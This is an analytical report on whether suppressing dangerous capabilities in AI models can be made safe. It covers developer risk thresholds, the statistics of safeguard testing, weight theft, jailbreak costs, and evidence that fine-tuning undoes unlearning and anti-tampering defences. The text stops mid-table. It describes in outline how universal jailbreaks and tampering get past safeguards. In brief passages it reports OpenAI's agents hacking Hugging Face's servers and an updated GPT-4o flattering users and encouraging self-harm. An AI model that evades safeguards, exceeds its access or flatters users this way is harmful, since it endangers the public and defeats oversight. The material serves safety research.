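OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It calls a capability High if it significantly increases the risk of such harm by existing routes, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of such harm by a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a Critical model, in simplified terms, as one that can find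 unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI uses the same two levels for AI that speeds up AI research. At the Critical level, the danger is that new capabilities emerge faster than people can oversee them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones. Anthropic labels the first class CB-1, which *CB Threat Models* matches to the policy's definition for known weapons, and the second CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 definition used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires a model that could stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new test seems more demanding.

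Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, use critical capability levels. Each marks the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes, without safeguards. In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels for lesser but still significant harm. Its critical levels for misuse cover weapons, cyber-attacks and large-scale manipulation, and all three refer to additional expected harm "at severe scale". This is close to the quantity in the formula, but Google doesn't define the scale numerically.

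The table compares the classes for chemical and biological weapons. Google's also include radiological and nuclear ones.

| Class | What the model makes possible | Size of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices can create known threats | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can complete the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention | Could reach millions of deaths |
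| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training can make and use known weapons | "Catastrophic", with no number |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-funded team can develop and use novel weapons without a top specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Google tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources gain help with an attack | Significant but not severe, with no number |
| Google critical level | The same actors gain help that adds more expected harm | Severe, with no number |

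Of the three, only OpenAI defines its basic unit of harm in figures. Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 implies a figure, since countries reported about seven million deaths from the disease. For catastrophic risk in general, Anthropic refers to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. It deals separately with the numerical definitions in laws such as California's SB 53, whose threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

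None of these classes comes with a stated tolerable frequency. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Google admits that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis and asks for safeguards in proportion to the risk. Without a stated limit, the formula can give very different results. If attempts and uplift stay the same and deaths rise from thousands to millions, the tolerable bypass share falls to a thousandth of its earlier value if the limit is inversely proportional to deaths, and to a millionth if it is inversely proportional to their square.

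OpenAI may fill part of this gap. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced an approach that would go beyond its current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

### What testing can and cannot prove

A developer that did choose a limit would still have to show that its safeguard meets it. Suppose that testers make n independent attempts to get past the safeguard and all of them fail. If the true bypass share is b, the chance of that result is (1 − b)^n. The largest b that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is the upper bound with 95% confidence:

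(1 − b)^n = 0.05, so b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Under this rule, a hundred failed attacks show only that the bypass share is probably below 3%. The table applies the rule to the running example, which has 0.18 added attacks a year before any safeguard.

| Standard | Limit on b | Trials needed, with no bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths per attack, T = 100 | 5.6% | 53 |
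| 1,000,000 deaths per attack, T = 100 | 0.056% | about 5,400 |
| 10,000 deaths, HSE criterion with α = 1 | 0.00056% | about 540,000 |
| 10,000 deaths, HSE criterion with α = 2 | 0.0000028% | about 108 million |

Each trial has to be a full attempt by someone with the skill, time and money of a real attacker. If each trial takes a tester two weeks, 5,400 trials would take more than 200 years of work. Automated prompts take much less work, but a thousand variations on one idea are closer to a single trial than to a thousand.

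If one trial succeeds, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the developer in the first row would need about 85 trials instead of 53. The developer could fix the fault and start again, but the earlier trials would then have tested a slightly different safeguard, and they would count in full only if the fix created no new weakness.

Developers acknowledge that testing has limits. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people may later achieve. Anthropic expects to keep its protections against known weapons strong enough, but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt. The 3/n rule applies only if future attackers resemble the testers, so it does not account for improved methods or adapting attackers.

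This arithmetic supports the argument that no suppression is good enough for the worst harms, because no developer could ever show that its failure rate is low enough. The conclusion needs two qualifications, however. First, a developer that cares about expected harm could use the average value of b instead of a 95% bound. If it starts by treating every value of b as equally likely, the average after n failed attacks is 1/(n + 2), about a third of the bound. The third row would then need about 180,000 trials, which is still impractical.

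The same limit applies to removal, since a hundred failed attempts to restore a capability don't prove that the next will fail. Removal has an advantage only if there is further evidence that the capability is gone, such as a finding that restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it from scratch. A tester can measure this in a few careful experiments, though a method that needs less training may still exist.

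### Layers and repairs

Defenders of suppression reply that safeguards should be judged by how often attackers get past the whole system and keep their access long enough to cause harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) takes this approach. It describes several layers of protection, arranged so that if one fails, others may prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alert. Google's list of possible safeguards includes safety training, monitoring, user verification and patching jailbreaks.

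Layers can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed if they fail independently. Suppose each of three layers lets through 5% of the attackers who reach it. Together they let through 0.05³, or 0.0125%. Testers attacking the whole system would need about 24,000 trials without a bypass to support that figure. Testers attacking each layer separately would need only 59 such trials per layer to support the 5% figure, or 177 in total.

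Most of that saving depends on assuming that the layers fail independently. If one attacker in 200 has a method that defeats all three, about 0.5% of attackers get through, forty times the share found by multiplying the layers' failure rates. Stealing the model's weights is an obvious example, since the classifiers and monitoring don't come with them. Testers can find such shared weaknesses only by attacking the whole system, and ruling out a rate of 0.5% takes about 600 trials.

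Patching also helps, because an attacker who needs months of assistance has to find a new bypass after each repair. The developer can test how quickly it responds by planting bypasses and timing the repairs. If monitors catch all of 60 independent planted bypasses within a week, they probably miss fewer than 5% of such bypasses. But real bypasses may be harder to notice than planted ones, and they stay open until someone notices them.

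The reply is convincing for slow attacks that kill thousands of people, where the tolerable bypass rate may be a few percent and the developer has time to intervene. It is much weaker for attacks that kill millions. The tolerable rate is then so low that even a small chance of a shared weakness matters more than all the results of the separate tests, and a model that could make a biological weapon without human help might leave little time for repairs.

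## What the adversary can reach: the interface, fine-tuning services or the weights

In the running example, the same suppressed model has a bypass share of 2% behind an interface and 90% once people can download it. The download leaves out most of what the developer built around the model. The table lists the main levels of access, from most to least controlled.

| Access | Who plausibly has it | Safeguards that still work | Can the developer see misuse? | Can the developer fix or withdraw the model? |
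|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts through a monitored service | Anyone with an account, or with someone else's | All of them | Often | Yes |
| Fine-tuning service | Paying customers | Classifiers and monitoring, but perhaps not refusal training | Partly, because customers can disguise their data | Yes |
| Insider access | Employees and contractors | Whichever ones the job doesn't switch off | Only through internal controls | Yes, unless the insider copies the weights |
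| Stolen weights | Crime groups, states and anyone they share with | Only changes to the weights that resist tampering | No | No |
| Openly released weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Only changes to the weights that resist tampering | No | No |

### Access through the developer's servers

A developer that serves a model can screen each exchange with classifiers and also log it under the user's account. The developer can then look for patterns over weeks of messages, which matters for slow attacks, where each request may look harmless by itself.

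Monitoring does find serious misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that some people used Claude, Anthropic's model, in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this partly because it runs the model itself. But a developer can only count the misuse it finds, so these cases can't be used to estimate how much it misses.

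Account bans offer limited protection because attackers can use other people's access. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that the security company Symantec caught with a decoy AI service. The tool searches the internet for models that owners have left open, then uses them to plan and run break-ins. Its operators work through a stranger's server or a stolen API key, the password a program uses to reach a model. The owner pays for the computing, and the operators have no account of their own for the provider to ban. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, though most came from people looking for exposed models or testing stolen keys.

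Requests made with a stolen API key to a commercial model still pass through the provider's classifiers. But the attacker saves the time it takes to open a new account after each ban, which is part of the evasion time in Clymer and colleagues' model. A developer that estimates this time by having its red team pass identity checks may therefore overestimate it.

In a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples and the developer trains a private version of the model on them. The tuned model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can still monitor it, apply classifiers to it or delete it, but the customer's examples may undo its refusal training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers have tampered with models through such services, and that reliably detecting disguised harmful data is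 still an open problem. Screening the data wouldn't be enough even if detection were reliable, because training on harmless examples can also weaken a model's safeguards. The developer therefore has to test the tuned model, or restore its safeguards after the customer's training, as some unlearning methods allow.

Casper and colleagues also discuss offering a fine-tuning service as a trial before an open release. The developer would not restrict the data customers train on, and would watch what they try to do with the model. Malicious customers would have little reason to disguise their data, though a patient one could wait for the weights to be released.

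### Insiders

Employees and contractors sometimes work with models that lack the public version's safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Claude Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests. The route had been open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

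Nobody took any weights. The contractors' API key let them send requests but not alter the model, so they would still have faced some obstacle if Anthropic had unlearned the dangerous knowledge. Refusal training also gives some protection in this situation. Insiders who can copy the weights are a different problem, because they can steal a model that is otherwise only served to users. Anthropic has described plans to require several people's approval for access to weights, to make that access temporary, and to plant fake weights as traps for intruders.

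### When someone else holds the weights

A person who holds the weights runs the model without the developer's classifiers. The developer cannot ban that person's account or see their requests. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which the holder can also change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore asks developers to assess both the model they release and the whole range of versions that other people could make from it. According to the framework, current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across that range.

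Running a stolen or downloaded model is cheap compared with training one. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that generating a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, costs less than half a cent. A thief also needs to know how the model's layers are arranged (its architecture), but might be able to infer this from the weights.

Open release is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. It could stop offering the model, but people would keep their copies and could pass them on.

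Some measures can slow the spread of model copies. The NTIA, a US government agency, suggests that the effectiveness of legal takedown requests may depend on a model's size, because large models are more likely to need commercial data centres. Researchers are also developing watermarks and other ways to identify models derived from an original, which help people trace copies but don't disable them.

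A developer could instead release only part of a model. It could keep some layers on its own servers, tie the model to secure hardware, or publish encrypted weights and keep the ability to encrypt inputs for them. Casper and colleagues consider these methods immature. Attackers can often reconstruct the hidden layers of small models, and nobody knows how the difficulty grows with size. Current encryption methods work only on models with tens of millions of parameters, while large language models have billions. These arrangements also aren't open releases in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently.

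### How people misuse altered open models

The clearest evidence of harm comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also report that people have shared language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, and that thousands of open-weight language models have versions trained to disable safeguards. Sites that host models can struggle to identify and remove the ones that break their rules.

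These reports leave little doubt that some people will remove safeguards and share the altered models. They provide much less evidence about catastrophic misuse. The number of altered models doesn't show how many attacks occur, and some people have good reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse. For example, after OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked their work. CBS News describes this case along with a letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

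The companies argue that open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. If they are right, releasing the weights could lower the uplift (Δp) and the harm from one success (H), but not b. This benefit is most plausible for cyber-attacks, where defenders can use the same model to repair software. A downloaded model seems less likely to help the public prepare for a new pathogen as quickly as someone could release it.

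### Who could steal the weights

Theft of the weights can move a model from the 2% row of the running example towards the 90% row. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It also defined five classes of attacker by operational capacity (OC), and five matching security levels (SL). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same classes to the theft of training methods.

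| Attackers | Rough upper limit for one operation | Examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but more access | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
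| OC4 | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million, with help from a state | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The security levels are cumulative. At SL2 a developer keeps weights only on servers and logs sensitive use, but insiders remain one of its biggest risks. SL3 limits how staff can interact with the weights and requires two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers, along with isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers and a completely isolated network for weights that aren't in production use.

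In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at that time and expected developers would need help from the national security community. The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes running models in data centers with strict partitions and one-way data links, which it says developers could build with proven technology. The design restricts connections and physical access and keeps the software fixed, so RAND recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response. A developer could perhaps offer a dangerous capability to a few vetted users this way, but not to the general public.

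### Where developers stand

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) security as a defence against opportunistic theft and ASL-3 security as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model needed it. In May 2025 the company amended the ASL-3 standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders under a state's influence. The closest level on RAND's scale was therefore SL3, but the match was not exact because SL3 covers insiders as well as outside criminals.

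Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's security must now protect against insider threats, and its recommendations to the industry refer to RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4). But Anthropic calls the security plans in its new roadmaps public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it can't commit to some measures unilaterally. Its stated protection still seems closest to SL3, so the leading state-backed groups remain a serious threat.

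Practice may lag behind policy elsewhere. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A developer that stores weights there doesn't meet even RAND's SL2 benchmark.

RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clear case is Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in 2023, and the arguable one is a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. There may have been other thefts, since many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they know about never become public.

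### How much theft a served model can tolerate

Let q be the chance that the weights leak to the whole pool of attackers. If the bypass share is 2% without a leak and 90% after one, the average is

b = (1 − q) × 2% + q × 90%

With 1,800 expected deaths a year from the unprotected model, small values of q make a large difference.

| q | b | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 36 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 52 |
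| 4% | 5.5% | 99 |
| 5% | 6.4% | 115 |
| 10% | 10.8% | 194 |
| 50% | 46.0% | 828 |

The limit on b in this example is 5.6%, and the model exceeds it once q is above about 4%. Lowering q by one percentage point prevents about 16 deaths a year, nearly as many as halving the interface's failure rate. The security of a served model's weights therefore limits how well suppression can work. A developer that tests the interface thoroughly but has no estimate of q has left out what may be the larger term.

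A leak is also permanent, so q grows for as long as the capability stays dangerous. If the chance of a leak is 2% each year, the chance that the weights have leaked reaches 5.9% after three years. To keep it below 4% for five years, the developer would have to hold the yearly chance to about 0.8%. RAND's security levels can't be used to confirm a figure like that, because they describe attackers that a system would "likely" stop. RAND also notes that repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. Five independent attempts with a 1% chance each give nearly a 5% chance of theft.

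### Whether thieves would share

This calculation assumes that stolen weights reach everyone. But few groups may be able to steal them, and a state may keep such an advantage to itself, in which case the effect is much smaller. In the running example of 200 attempts a year, the limit holds as long as people with the weights make no more than eight of those attempts. This is the same 4% as before because the average depends only on the expected share of attempts that use the stolen weights.

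Suppose there is a 20% chance of theft, and that the thief makes two of the 200 attempts. If stolen weights then become public one time in ten, the expected share is about 2.2%, b is 3.9%, and the model passes with about 71 deaths a year. If they become public one time in four, the expected share is about 5.2% and the model fails with 118. The objection can therefore justify suppression even when theft is fairly likely, but only if stolen weights usually stay secret.

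There is some reason to doubt that it would. Intelligence agencies are among the organisations best able to keep secrets, yet the breaches RAND cites include secrets spilled from America's National Security Agency and a collection of CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks said it had obtained. A state that steals weights would have to protect them from the same kinds of attack it used. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who can't use a stolen training method might sell it to someone who can. Weights seem at least as easy to sell, because the buyer doesn't have to train anything.

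The two known leaks both became public, but they are weaker evidence because a theft that the perpetrators kept quiet about would be much less likely to appear on the list. For the largest models, the need for expensive hardware also limits how many people could use a leaked copy, though attackers can rent hardware or use someone else's. On balance, the claim that few groups can steal well-protected weights is better supported than the claim that those groups will keep them to themselves.

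Even thieves who never share the weights may not be typical attackers. A state with its own weapons scientists might gain little from help with known pathogens, but it could gain more from help with novel ones and would have the means to use that help. Counting such a state as two ordinary attempts could then understate the harm.

Removing the capability would protect the developer if any of this were wrong. If the developer removed it from the served model as well, and restoring it were hard enough to keep b at 5% after a leak, the model would stay below 5.6% at any value of q. For an attack that kills a million people, the limit on b is 0.056%. Even with an interface that nobody could bypass, a suppressed model would stay within that limit only if q were below about 0.06%, or one in 1,600. With the capability removed, q could be as high as 1.1%.

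## What it costs to undo suppression

The bypass shares in the running example, 2% behind an interface and 90% for downloaded weights, are invented. Testers have measured how much time, money and training it takes to bring back a suppressed capability. To judge from these measurements whether the shares are realistic, a developer also has to estimate how many attackers have the skill and budget to restore the capability, and whether one attacker's success would save the others the work.

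### Expert time against served models

For models behind an interface, a common measure is how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any harmful request in a given area. The UK AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards of leading companies' models and found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025). The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of similarly capable models without safeguards, so an attacker with such a jailbreak gets almost the full uplift.

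An expert took 10 minutes to get one model to answer biological requests, using a publicly known weakness. Getting such answers from a model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. The institute expects novices, who are the attackers in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, to take far longer, but it gives no measurement for them.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's work, gives more of these times. On a single model, biological requests took the testers about five hours and other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. These gaps are another reason to apply the formula to one route to harm at a time.

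Davies attributes the improvement to companies' spending on classifiers and safety training, not to smarter models. In a public competition to attack models, the models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A more capable model usually offers more uplift, so the added harm grows with each new model unless the developer also pays for better safeguards.

Results from 2026 are similar. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for cyber-attack requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious request in the test, including multi-step tasks. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. In February 2026 the institute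 announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which may make expert hours a less useful measure of how hard suppression is to undo.

At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,400 and 10 minutes costs $33. Clymer and colleagues give their novice a budget of up to $30,000, so the novice could afford either if an expert were willing to do the work.

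### The price of an automated search

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, estimates the cost in dollars. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four served models with 1,500 jailbreaks built from known techniques. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and experts assembled the other 500. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyber-attacks.

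| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-assembled ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Skill made a large difference on the two weaker models. For Grok, 6% of the random jailbreaks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert ones. The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they leave out the cost of building it. But according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), anyone could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching.

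The zeros don't show that the models have no universal jailbreaks. By the 3/n rule, no success in 1,000 random trials means that the true success rate is probably below 0.3%. But at 0.3%, another 1,000 trials would have a 95% chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak. The tests also excluded automated searches that adapt to a model's responses. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although the institute had developed one for that model in six hours. OpenAI's repairs may explain part of the difference, but a test built from known techniques can't rule out that a new technique would work.

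GPT-5.6 Sol's result also seems to depend heavily on the safeguards around the model. OpenAI reports that on its own set of cyber jailbreaks, the model refused only 59% of requests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. These jailbreaks differ from the leaderboard's attacks, so the comparison is loose. But if classifiers stopped many of the requests that Sol would have answered, a thief with Sol's weights could get those answers much more easily than the leaderboard suggests.

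### What bounty programmes measure

Bounty programmes pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, so they test what a large and varied group can do. Anthropic ran one on an early model guarded by classifiers, offering up to $15,000. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and found no universal jailbreak, but the classifiers also blocked too many harmless questions to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight test questions, one of them using a single universal jailbreak.

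These results are closer to a bypass share than expert times are, because they include the people who failed. Four of the 339 participants succeeded, or 1.2%, with an upper bound of about 2.7% at 95% confidence. A b of 2% is therefore plausible for the interface of a well-guarded model, and even the upper bound is below the 5.6% limit in the running example.

But the participants averaged only about 11 hours each, while a determined attacker could continue for months. The participants also had a reason to report what they found. If the one person with a universal jailbreak had published it instead, many of the other 338 could have used it until Anthropic fixed the weakness.

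OpenAI has offered more money for a similar result. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports a reward of $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that gets GPT-5.5 to answer five biological questions without triggering moderation. A reward gives someone who finds a jailbreak an alternative to selling it to an attacker, but its size doesn't show how hard the task is.

### How repairs and bans change the cost

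An expert's seven hours buy access only until the developer closes the gap. Suppose that an attacker needs f hours to find a bypass, that it works for L hours of use, and that replacing a banned account takes g hours. The attacker then has access for this share of the working time:

L / (L + f + g)

The table uses seven hours for f and an invented delay of 20 hours for each ban.

| How long each bypass works | Repairs only | Repairs and bans |
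|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (about a month of work) | 96% | 86% |
| 40 hours (a week) | 85% | 60% |
| 8 hours (a day) | 53% | 23% |
| 1 hour | 13% | 4% |

Monthly repairs barely reduce an expert's access, but repairs within a day cut it by nearly half. Less skilled attackers lose much more access. Someone who needs 200 hours to find a bypass has access 44% of the time with monthly repairs and 17% with weekly ones, even without bans.

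The formula assumes that every repair forces an attacker to start the search from scratch, which may be too favourable to the developer. Penligent says that after OpenAI had fixed the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks the institute reported, the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones. An attacker who knows one weakness may find a related one in much less than seven hours.

Even so, repairs turn a one-time effort into a recurring one. Davies adds that attackers developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress, so a developer has to keep measuring f as well as L.

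### Whether unlearned facts come back

Refusal training does little to stop someone who has the model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can remove it with few resources, and according to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Unlearning should protect better, because a model can't output facts it no longer contains.

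A tester can't find out whether the facts are gone by retraining the model on them, because that would teach them again. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger solved this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They chose independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others, and split them into two groups, T and V. They made the model unlearn both groups, fine-tuned it on T alone, and tested it on V. If the model can then recall the facts in V, they must have been in the weights all along.

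The idea has a precise form. Let θ be the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and Y the answer to a question that nobody could guess. Unlearning has removed the answer completely if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity provides about another. When it is zero, the treated weights have the same probability distribution whatever the answer is.

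Deeb and Roger mainly used the open-weight model Llama 3 8B. They tested RMU and two other unlearning methods: Gradient Difference, which lowers the probability of the unwanted text while preserving other text, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They used four question sets, covering the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, WMDP questions, and the birth years of invented people. Each set had five groups of 157 facts, with four groups (628 facts) used for T and the fifth for V. They removed near-duplicates from WMDP. They applied unlearning to facts written as ordinary prose but tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so that a change of format couldn't explain the result.

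Their measure is the recovery rate, the treated model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. This figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is still roughly 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

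Stronger unlearning badly damaged the model without removing the facts. Even when RMU was applied to the historical dates so heavily that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, retraining still recovered much of the accuracy on the dates.

The result was different for the invented birthdays, where the recovery rate was below 35% for Gradient Difference and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V after the same retraining, so the first two methods may have removed nearly all of the facts. These recovery rates come from a corrected dataset. In the first version, some names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining seemed to recover the lost facts. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find the duplicates and replace them.

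They had taught the model these birthdays by fine-tuning, and they suspect that such knowledge is more superficial and easier to reverse. The randomness of the facts may also have mattered, and one dataset isn't enough to separate the two explanations. Either way, success at unlearning facts a developer has just added doesn't show that the developer can unlearn what a model learned in pretraining.

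Deeb and Roger also used the birthdays to check that the test can detect hidden facts. They taught the birthdays to one half of a model's layers and applied unlearning only to the other half, so the birthdays were certain to remain in the model. Accuracy on the birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

Poor recovery on this test doesn't prove removal, because a method could hide each fact in a different way. The test also covers facts rather than skills. A skill can't be cleanly divided into independent groups, because someone who relearns half of programming can probably work out some of the rest.

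Other researchers reached similar conclusions with much less training. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) reports that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples recovered most of the supposedly lost knowledge. Because the examples were unrelated, this result is especially hard to explain as re-teaching, the fault that Feng and colleagues found in some other tests. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) reports that unlearning was undone within 16 steps of fine-tuning, where each step updates the weights once using a small batch of examples.

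### Methods built to resist tampering

These failures led researchers to design safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. During training, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights θ so that the attacked copy still refuses. If A(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack A, and L measures how harmful the resulting model is, training tries to reduce the average of L(A(θ)) over many attacks, while a separate term preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

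Another method, SEAM, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. It reduces the cosine similarity between the change to the weights that harmful training would make and the change that ordinary useful training would make. This similarity is 1 when the changes point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If it gets close to −1, each training step towards harmful answers also reduces the model's general competence.

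Papers on methods of this kind have reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. In a survey, Casper and colleagues report that the best result under independent testing was only several hundred steps. They also argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make undoing them burdensome enough.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues showed how such a gap can arise. They re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful text. Small changes to the fine-tuning set-up, sometimes just a different random seed, defeated defences that had passed their developers' tests. Deeb and Roger also tested RepNoise and, after a thorough search over training settings, restored accuracy to the level they got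 by fine-tuning the original model.

Searching over configurations in this way gives an attacker a much better chance of success than a single attempt. Suppose a defence survives 95% of fine-tuning configurations. An attacker who tries 40 independent ones has an 87% chance that at least one works, since 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ is about 0.87. Each failed attempt against a served model might lead to a ban, but an attacker who has the weights can keep trying in private as often as they like.

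*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) built this kind of search into a standard test. It applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, including five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, and tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model. Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, based on whether an answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. An attack counted only if it lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. Every model, hardened or not, scored at least 0.74 for harmfulness under the attack that worked best on it.

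That condition on general ability matters because without it, some attacked models complied with harmful requests but may have become too damaged to give useful help. Even with it, a convincing answer may be wrong. Hossain and colleagues also focused on safeguards that make a model refuse, not on those meant to leave it without dangerous knowledge. Their results are strong evidence that tampering removes refusals, but weaker evidence about how much dangerous knowledge the models have.

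An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM with two simple attacks that involve no further training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered before and after the more effective attack, for each of three public sets of requests.

| Version of the model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
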